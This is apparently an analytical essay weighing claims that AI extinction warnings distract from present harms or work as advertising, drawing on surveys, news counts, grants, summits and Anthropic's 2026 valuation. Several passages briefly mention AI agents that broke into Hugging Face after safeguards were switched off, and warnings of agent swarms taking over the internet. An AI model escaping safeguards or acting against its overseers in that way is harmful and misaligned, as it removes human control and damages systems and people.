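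Calo's premise about advertising is that AI scientists would like others to think their work important, and that a business, agency or teacher who hears how powerful AI is may fear being left behind without it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the same point in Wong's (2023) Atlantic article, *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. Some customers do fear being left behind, but others might avoid a product whose makers call it deadly, and Calo's argument doesn't show which reaction is more common.

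Calo imagined American policymakers concluding that they must not lose the race with China by investing too little or regulating too much. He thought it "telling" that Sam Altman of OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. Calo doesn't mention that Altman withdrew the threat after a backlash, as Wong reported. The episode suggests that OpenAI disliked some binding rules, but it doesn't show that the extinction warning was a way of escaping them. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons could just as easily lead a government to demand licences and inspections.

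### Effect, motive and truth

Calo knows and respects many of the signers, counts some as mentors and friends, and believes that most of them are "genuinely concerned" about extinction. But he also says that factors other than technical concerns, including market forces, were almost certainly behind the statement.

To see how these fit together, it helps to separate three claims:

- **effect:** the people who warn gain by it;
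- **motive:** they warn in order to gain;
- **truth:** the warning is false.

Suppose a locksmith tells his neighbours that burglaries are rising. He will probably sell more locks whether or not he is right. He may be speaking up because business is slow, or because thieves broke into his own house last week. To find out whether he is right, the neighbours have to check how many burglaries there have been.

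Calo's premises about cost, advertising and China all support the claim that the warning has the effect of serving its authors. They describe consequences, so evidence about budgets, sales and laws could confirm or refute them, whatever Altman or anyone else privately believes.

Calo's case on motive is weaker. He infers the motive from what the companies gain, and he offers his two explanations only as possible reasons. The inference also applies to only some of the signers, because others, such as an infectious-disease physician and a climate writer, have no AI to sell. The companies did not exactly lead the call, as he says they did, because the statement reached the AI labs only after well-known researchers had seen it.

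Even if every signer is sincere, commercial interest could still influence which worries the public hears. A company may employ people with many worries and find it convenient to let them voice the ones that harm its business least. This may be close to what Calo means by market forces, but to establish it he would need to show that companies encourage talk of extinction while discouraging talk of bias or surveillance.

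The claim that the warning is false depends only on the premise that the risk is low. Calo's points about cost, advertising, China and scarce attention would be just as plausible without that premise, but they don't help a reader judge whether AI could kill everyone. Calo seems to see this, because after calling the risk low he turns to the signers' interests with the word "Regardless". By the end of the essay, he no longer keeps the two questions separate. He writes of "pretending that AI poses an existential threat", which implies that the danger is unreal and the warners are insincere, although he had said that most of them meant it.

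Calo's conclusion that the warning harms society also depends on the risk being low. If the chance of extinction were 10 percent, the warning could make AI companies richer and still be well worth heeding. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 sounds low, but it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Calo's argument works only if the risk is so low, or so hard to reduce, that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. He gives no estimate of the risk, and his argument that it is low takes up only a few lines. Lajoie and Sridhar make a much fuller case.

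Calo does not appear to have publicly revised the essay's argument since 2023. The incidents of 2026 give him a reason to revisit the premise that the risk is low, although they did not demonstrate most of the steps that would lead to extinction.

### The weight on "priority"

Calo anticipates the reply that society could deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction. He agrees that it could in theory, but says that in practice every hour and dollar has other uses. He finds support in the statement's call to make reducing the risk of extinction a global "priority". People set priorities because they can't do everything, so on his reading the signers had accepted that something else must wait.

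Calo is right that making something a priority means putting it ahead of something else. But the statement puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't rank it against bias or surveillance. Money for work on extinction could come out of a government's AI budget, but it could also come from defence, new spending, or companies that would otherwise have spent it on making AI more powerful. Calo assumes that it would be taken from work on present harms, as if the world had one fixed fund for AI problems. That is possible, and perhaps likely for something like a legislative committee's time, but it doesn't follow from the word "priority".

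Lazar and colleagues emphasized the same word, but their complaint that extinction from AI was less urgent than other harms was more about timing than scarcity. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work on the risks it already has. This makes work on present harms a kind of practice for handling later ones. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones, which suggests that some of the money Calo sees as contested could serve both purposes.

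### Other critics in the same weeks

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, went further than Calo on all three claims. She had left Google in 2019 after clashing with it over military work and other matters. In a speech in Berlin in June 2023, she said there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*). She told Wong that someone was using a "ghost story" to hijack attention, and that GPT-4 only added data and parameters without fundamentally changing how such systems work. That technical argument has held up poorly, because a system can become much more capable without a new principle.

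Whittaker's deeper concern was power. She told Context, a news site, that the AI boom extended a business built on collecting people's data, which only a few companies can afford to run on the largest scale. She therefore favoured privacy laws that would deprive those companies of data, and organised labour, such as the Hollywood writers who were trying to limit AI in their work. She distrusted the new AI agency that Altman had proposed because she expected the companies to shape and weaken it. While Calo worried about rules that were too light, Whittaker feared that the industry would come to control even rules that looked strict.

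Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that the "sci-fi narrative" distracts people from problems they could start working on now. Her explanation was that algorithmic harms fall mainly on marginalised people and are easy for others to ignore, whereas the end of civilisation would hurt the privileged too. If she is right, talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms even if every speaker were honest and no company planned it or profited from it.

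Lazar and colleagues were the most cautious about whether the warning was true. They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance that a future system would go rogue, but argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do similar damage much sooner. This argument works well for engineered pathogens and cyberattacks but less well for loss of control, where no person is directing the system. They also thought that the rules proposed by the industry's leaders would "further cement their power", and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems built at all.

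The critics therefore disagreed about which rules the companies wanted. Calo suspected they wanted light rules, while Lazar and colleagues suspected they wanted rules that would favour the leading firms. A company could want both light rules for itself and high barriers for newcomers, but testing each suspicion requires different evidence.

In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders separated groups that Calo had treated as one. They called people who fear extinction "doomsayers", people who work on present harms "reformers", and people who talk of terrorists and a race with China "warriors". They suspected commercial motives mostly among the warriors. If that division is roughly right, it weakens Calo's fourth premise, because the people demanding victory over China were often not the people warning of extinction. Schneier and Sanders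 sided with the reformers and feared distraction as much as Calo did. But they thought civilisation "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time", and they wanted people who fear extinction to oppose present-day exploitation by AI too.

Critics of the people giving the warning didn't all agree on what to do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also dismissed the fear of extinction as unscientific and said that regulation might create a cartel of approved AI vendors. He concluded, as Meyer reported, that everyone should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", which is advice that an investor can profit from too.

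In January 2025 Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from press criticism of this kind. Their version lists four effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, executives who favour self-regulation dominating policy debates, companies framing public discussion around the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. It has no premise about motive or the size of the risk. This makes it easier to test than Calo's essay, but it also proves less, because someone could accept that all four effects occur and still think the danger grave enough to justify them.

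### Philip Ball's version in 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the science writer Philip Ball returned to the argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He went further than Calo in defending the individuals' motives. He believed that Coxon had left because he was worried and that his colleague Evan Hubinger had spoken in good faith. Citing Jack Stilgoe of University College London, Ball argued that apocalyptic claims may hide real dangers such as fraud and deepfakes "whether intentionally or not".

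He also named a benefit that Calo had not. Saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face went rogue shifts blame to the software and away from OpenAI, the company testing them. Ball pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left the agents a route to the internet. His warning about language is fair, though California's lawsuit against OpenAI two months later suggests that some people still held the company responsible.

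Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball moved the charge from individuals to the whole industry. He argued that AI companies had been free to set the terms of the debate and had spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. He thought the companies had done this so well that they now seemed to believe the myth themselves. He called the result "narrative capture".

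Ball explains sincere warnings better than Calo's essay does, because in his account the marketing produced the belief. But this means that sincere and cynical warnings both support his account, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. His claim that the industry imposed the story also fits poorly with the history. The industry may well have amplified the story, but Turing and Good set out versions of it decades before any of today's AI companies existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom and a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines.

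By late 2026, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, some people suspected that calls to slow AI down were a cover for cutting the enormous sums companies had committed to a race none of them could win. The journal did not endorse this suspicion. In 2023, critics had instead suspected that warnings would attract investment. Both could be true at different times, but a theory of self-interest that fits either result explains very little unless its supporters say beforehand what they expect to see.

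| Alleged benefit | What one would expect to observe if it were real |
|---|---|
| Present harms get less attention | News coverage, funding and laws on bias, surveillance or lost work shrink, or grow more slowly, when talk of extinction rises |
| Warning is cheaper than repair | Companies spend little on preventing extinction and accept no costly limits because of it |
| Advertising | Customers, investors or recruits respond better to a company after it warns of extinction |
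| Support for a race with China | Officials cite the danger when they fund AI companies or reject regulation |
| Rules that favour large firms | Companies that warn also back binding rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and governments adopt them |
| Blame shifts to the software | Courts, regulators and the press treat breaches as acts of AI and go easier on the company |
| Cover for spending less | Companies that call for a slowdown cut their own investment soon afterwards |

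## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

The best-known statement of the distraction argument is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. In the headline, the journal told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quote and attack the editorial's closing call for "serious discussion about actual risks".

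Swoboda and colleagues find two complaints in the editorial. The editors thought that talk of doom pushes countries into a race to develop AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. They also thought it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the debate. Both complaints could be right without anybody caring less about biased algorithms. For the headline to be right as well, several things have to happen in turn:

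1. A warning of extinction spreads through the news and among officials.
2. People have limited attention and institutions have limited money and time, so some of it moves to extinction.
3. It comes out of work on present harms, and not out of something else.
4. Present harms end up with less concern, less money or weaker laws than they would otherwise have had.

Writers on both sides tend to skip the third step. Calo more or less assumed it when he argued that every dollar has other uses. The fourth is hard to test because it compares the real world with one in which nobody gave the warning. The critics could still be right if spending on algorithmic bias doubled but would have tripled without the warning.

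The worry is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace an early version to a 2016 *Nature* article by Calo and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one specialist in the arts and humanities remarked that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* gives an example of what might go unnoticed. A medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but nobody outside the industry knows the full impact because the data aren't public. If outsiders have to press companies for such figures, a focus on extinction could leave them less time to do it.

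Some people who argue that extinction warnings distract from present harms work for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, who was then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere. Anyone who distrusts a company's warning about extinction should probably be just as wary when a company calls such warnings a distraction.

Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also thought the two kinds of risk were connected: if addictive algorithms feed a mental health crisis, for example, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan argued in their TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. These replies show that the two concerns can coexist, but a particular newspaper, foundation or parliament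 might still neglect one in favor of the other.

### What readers worry about after a warning

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. In 2024 they recruited 10,800 people online, each for one of three experiments: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone or political slant from affecting the answers.

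Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The first study asked whether AI would cause or be capable of causing a problem. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this might combine two questions, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. The table shows how the average rating changed among people who read the extinction headlines.

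| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
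| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The researchers had registered 69 in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent test by luck.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly raised it. Even after reading these headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

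The result that best supports the critics comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated how much bias, false information and similar harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower. After the correction, this result has a P value of 0.051, just over the conventional limit of 0.05. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its published P value implies a range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Study 2. But Study 3 recruited only Americans, and half of the people in Study 2 were British, so it can't show whether the drop was real in Britain.

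Other surveys suggest that people can hold both worries. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 dangers, both groups rated existential dangers less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 preprint by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of its authors work for advocacy groups that want the public to act, so they have a practical reason to get this right, but also a strategy to promote. If they are right, the warning has probably been too weak to push other worries out of most people's minds.

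A large, immediate effect on readers therefore looks unlikely. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article makes a stronger claim, but Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The main limitation is that ratings don't force people to choose between dangers. A person can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but an editor has only one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget and a legislative committee has limited time. Some of the studies also included ranking questions, which do force a choice, but the published test of the distraction argument relies on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of coverage. Even if no reader's concern changed, ministers could still hold a summit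 on extinction because a few famous scientists had urged them to.

### News coverage and searches

Counts of news stories suggest that extinction has never dominated coverage of AI's risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the harms each article described and sort them into seven categories, and checked samples of its work by hand. About 12,400 articles mentioned at least one harm.

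Of the American articles, 37.3 percent covered social, economic and environmental harms, 31.1 percent covered malicious use such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20.2 percent covered discrimination and toxic content. The category that includes extinction and loss of control appeared in 20 percent, but it also covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break. An article can fall into several categories. Outlets on the right wrote more often about AI annihilating humankind, while those on the left wrote more about unreliable products.

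*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which analysed news from 27 countries, found that existential risks made up a small part of the reporting. They ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and content safety, and ahead of environmental risks. The low ranking of environmental risks slightly supports the critics, because data centres' energy and water use is among the present harms they most often say people overlook. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a much smaller Swedish study, coders judged 9 of 74 articles to be mainly about risk and 16 to be about ethics.

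*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD paper that found growing coverage of deepfakes, child safety, fraud and cyberattacks, and job disruption. It also cautions that each topic's prominence varies a lot over time.

That variation is a problem for all these counts. Allaham and colleagues could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. Their totals also cover almost three years, so stories about extinction could have crowded out others for several weeks in the summer of 2023 without changing the totals much.

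In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, compared Google searches before, during and after the spring of that year, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the 2023 statement brought existential risk into the news. A simple comparison would be misleading, because ChatGPT had increased searches for almost everything to do with AI.

He therefore used a simple causal model. It assumes that general interest in AI raises both searches about existential risk and searches about, say, algorithmic bias. It then asks whether interest in existential risk has any further effect on searches about bias once general interest is taken into account. Some of his results, in standard deviations, were:

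| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95 percent interval | Change in searches after the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
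| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

A change of 0.3 standard deviations is moderate, about the same as moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. For most topics the effect could well be zero. Interest in existential risk seems to have raised interest in some of its critics, including Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.

The copyright result supports the critics. Searches about copyright rose a great deal over the period, but according to Grunewald's model, they would have risen more without the talk of existential risk. He pointed out that copyright is a broad subject, most of which has nothing to do with AI. He put less emphasis on the result for AI ethics, where the estimated effect is small but its range is also entirely below zero.

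He was right to call this evidence weak. The model treats all the other influences on searches as independent of each other, which he admitted was probably false. A court case about AI and copyright, for example, could raise searches on one topic in a week when existential risk happened to be out of the news. He also noted that Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster around or after the surge of interest in existential risk. But people may follow a critic because they enjoy the quarrel, without learning anything about surveillance.

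The evidence that extinction warnings distracted the news media from present harms is therefore weak, though these studies can't rule out that they did so briefly in 2023. If anything, the dispute seems to have given the best-known critics a bigger audience.

### Grants, ethics teams and company research

Grunewald also checked whether groups that work on present harms had lost funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another such group, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

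Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have chosen some of these grants before the warnings spread. Grunewald thought his figures made an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but that a slower, milder loss was still possible. A few grants from two foundations also can't show what governments and universities did with much larger sums. The evidence on funding is thinner than the evidence on readers or newspapers, and it doesn't justify confidence in either direction.

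Some of the best-known cuts to ethics teams at technology companies came before the 2023 statement, so it can't have caused them. Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft had dissolved one of its ethics teams by March 2023. These dates weaken what otherwise looks like better evidence for the critics, since people lost their jobs and the work stopped. Calo himself said companies made such layoffs because the stock market had rewarded them. In 2024 OpenAI also broke up the group it had created to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Both kinds of team cost money and slow down products, which probably explains the cuts better than competition between the teams does.

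A subtler version of the charge may still be true. An executive who had signed an extinction warning could perhaps cut an ethics team with less embarrassment, because the company still looked responsible. Evidence for this would have to show that companies whose leaders signed later cut their ethics teams more deeply than similar companies whose leaders did not.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper about the neglect of deskilling and addiction, suggests that companies and academics work on some risks and not others because of factors such as the law, profit and how easily people can identify a harm. Companies will probably give priority to discrimination, hate speech and harmful content, because regulators can fine them or force them out of a market. Damage to people's skills or mental health is harder to identify. These explanations need testing, but if they are right, some present harms get attention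 because the law requires it, while others are neglected for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

Extinction does not seem to preoccupy specialists either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose from a list of 24 dangers the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6 percent. The short period favours present harms, since many people who fear extinction expect it later. Even so, experts who had lost interest in present harms would probably have chosen differently.

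### Summits and laws

The critics have a better case about official agendas. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers from 2018 to 2023 on the risks and harms of large AI models. They sorted these risks and harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They said that, in contrast to this research, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, two of the main international efforts to govern AI, had put speculative catastrophes first. They called the difference a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks.

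This version of the argument could hold even if the warnings changed no reader's mind. Researchers and newspapers can keep covering present harms while the people who write the agenda for ministers choose other topics. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that the communities AI harms most also have little say in those decisions. The weakness is that they counted papers about harms but counted nothing to support their claim about the official agenda, and they did not show what the agenda would have been without the warnings.

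Grunewald reports that three of the four round tables on risk at the British summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. He counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, even though his own work is closer to the existential-risk side.

The organisers had said at the outset that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. Grunewald found this reasonable, and so did Swoboda and colleagues, who noted that climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. The comparison is fair only if someone does deal with the problems left to others. A government that leaves bias to its domestic regulators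 but gives them no new powers has in effect dropped the issue.

Later events in Britain give mixed evidence. Around the time of the summit, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. So an institution that grew out of the warnings did turn away from a present harm. But the government wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, some of which are also present harms.

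Government action gives the critics less support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when concern about extinction was still fresh, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

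Swoboda and colleagues take Newsom's choices as a sign that politicians can deal with present harms while judging proposals about the future critically. That is true of Newsom, but the legislature had already spent a good deal of time on the bill he vetoed, and Calo had said that time was scarce. One of Newsom's objections to the bill was that focusing on the biggest models could cause people to overlook dangers from smaller ones, which sounds similar to the distraction argument.

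The American evidence is also out of date. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, as Allaham and colleagues mention, so it no longer shows that the federal government protects people from present harms. But the order also covered extreme risks, and the rescission applied to both. Politicians who think regulation holds back the industry will tend to oppose both kinds of rule, and their opposition may have done more to weaken protection from present harms than any warning about extinction did.

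Official agendas are therefore the only place where the warnings probably drew some attention from present harms, mostly at international meetings in 2023. There is much less sign of this in laws. A better test would count bills, hearings and enforcement cases on present harms before and after May 2023, and compare countries where the warnings had a lot of influence with those where they had little.

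### Cause and coincidence

Swoboda and colleagues give the fullest philosophical reply to the distraction argument, though one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which takes a side in the dispute. For each of the four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

The first supposed effect of extinction warnings is hype that attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. They accept that technology executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but note that powerful companies are prominent in most debates that affect them. Tobacco and energy executives gained that prominence while playing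 down the dangers of their products.

They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline, because a present failure was damaging the brand. They also cite a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to fear its technology would have little reason to silence such warnings, although it might still want to choose which risks the public hears about.

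On the remaining effect, a shift in legislation towards AI that doesn't exist yet, Swoboda and colleagues rely on Biden's order and Newsom's decisions. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". That is fair to much of what the critics published in 2023, which offered assertions more often than data. Their paper makes a weaker case that the warnings did not distract. It relies heavily on Grunewald's analysis for evidence that attention to present harms held up, so the two should not count as independent findings. Talk of extinction could also have added to a trend that ChatGPT had started, even if it was not the main cause.

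They also concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction, and their example shows where priorities would conflict. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudiced material from a model's training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this does nothing to stop a capable system from pursuing the wrong goals. If a developer has one team and one deadline, the two will disagree about what the team should work on. Other measures, such as letting outsiders inspect a model before its release, could serve both.

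How much such conflicts matter depends on how large the risk of extinction is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) restates the critics' case. It calls for immediate action on job losses, bias and concentrated computing power, and argues that none of the preconditions for a catastrophe, such as AI that improves itself or strategically pursues the wrong goals, has appeared. The Hugging Face breach the following summer and METR's findings on faster research have since made that argument harder to defend, though neither amounts to a catastrophe in progress. Grunewald concluded in his own study that the distraction argument was not very important, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about.

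## Whether extinction warnings work as advertising

For an extinction warning to sell AI, someone at a company has to say that its product could end humanity, and people who hear this have to conclude that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Then investors have to pay more for the company, customers have to buy from it, or skilled people have to want to work there. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the theory that these warnings are advertising, described the implied sales pitch on Astral Codex Ten as the claim that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business.

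Critics call this criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes him defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists who believed a company's boasts about its product and only disagreed that the effects were good. If a social media company claims that it can steer people's minds, a critic who warns that it is doing so repeats the company's claim for free. Applying the word to people who warn about their own company's product stretches its meaning a little, because the critic and the promoter then work for the same company.

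Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, applied the word to the warnings that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026. Seymour doesn't doubt that both men meant what they said. He thinks such warnings present the insiders' own work as supremely important and in need of enormous investment, and even turn the danger into a reason to keep building, so that conscientious people get there before careless ones. He also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In his view, the warnings first use "goal" as a handy description of what a system does, then use it to mean something inside the system that causes its behaviour. He may be right, but the damage done by the agents that broke into Hugging Face was the same whether or not they had goals of their own.

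In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the greater threat is the companies' effect on the environment. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues more cautiously that a warning can be true and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". AI companies have spent so much that they need people to use AI in every part of their lives, and people will do that only for something remarkable.

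Serazio's version of the argument is about the effect of the warnings, so it doesn't require anyone to be lying or conspiring. Alexander's reply that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies doesn't refute it, because that reply only addresses their motives.

### The release of GPT-2

The best-known precedent is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. OpenAI published only a small version because, it said, it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

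The warning clearly attracted attention, but it is harder to say whether it attracted money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, five months after the announcement. The timing is suggestive, but both companies had reasons for the deal unrelated to the warning. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March to raise money, and Microsoft gained a large customer for its cloud computing service. OpenAI had no paying customers for its language models until 2020, so the GPT-2 case can't show how a warning affects sales.

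OpenAI had also published samples of the model's writing, including a fluent news story about talking unicorns. Readers could see the model's ability in these samples, so nobody can now separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the warning. And the warning was about spam and fake news, which are much smaller dangers than extinction.

### Anthropic's rising price

Anthropic is the obvious modern test, because its people warn more than most and investors have given it a lot of money. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cited a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion in December 2025. Anthropic (2026) lists a round in May 2026 that raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

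Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, and later sales to its banks at the offer price brought the total to about $93.5 billion. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both fell more than 2 percent that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

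Anthropic's 17 percent first-day rise is almost no evidence of whether the warnings worked as advertising. The investors and bankers who settled on the $83 offer price had already heard the warnings, so that price probably reflected any effect they had. Banks also tend to set the offer price below what buyers will pay. First-day rises in the United States have averaged roughly 19 percent since 1980, according to figures kept by Jay Ritter, a specialist in flotations at the University of Florida, so Anthropic's was fairly ordinary.

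The growth in Anthropic's valuation over the previous year is more interesting, but its sales grew too. The table compares each valuation with the most recent full quarter's revenue, multiplied by four to give a yearly rate.

| | Valuation | Latest full quarter's revenue | Valuation divided by yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $300 billion | $1.4 billion | 54 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | about $4.7 billion | 51 |
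| Close on 19 November 2026 | $1,750 billion | $16.8 billion | 26 |

The figure of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 is inferred from two sources. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year as $16.29 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45 percent from the second. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first.

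Between December and November, Anthropic's valuation grew about sixfold and its quarterly revenue about twelvefold. Investors were paying half as much for each dollar of sales after the September warnings as they had in May, which makes a large premium for such warnings unlikely. A small premium is still possible, because the ratio of valuation to sales usually falls as a company gets bigger, Anthropic's growth had slowed, and investors were nervous about AI shares that week. The valuations also count shares in slightly different ways. But sales growth that fast would have made the company much more valuable even if its staff had never mentioned extinction.

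The price doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warnings, either. Suppose the probability of extinction is *p*. If humanity survives, a dollar invested in Anthropic becomes *A* dollars, and a dollar in government bonds becomes *B*. The expected payoffs are (1 − *p*)*A* and (1 − *p*)*B*, so whichever investment is better at *p* = 0 is also better at *p* = 0.5. The Business Times made the same point, writing that investors profit if the fears are overblown and that nothing will matter if they are right.

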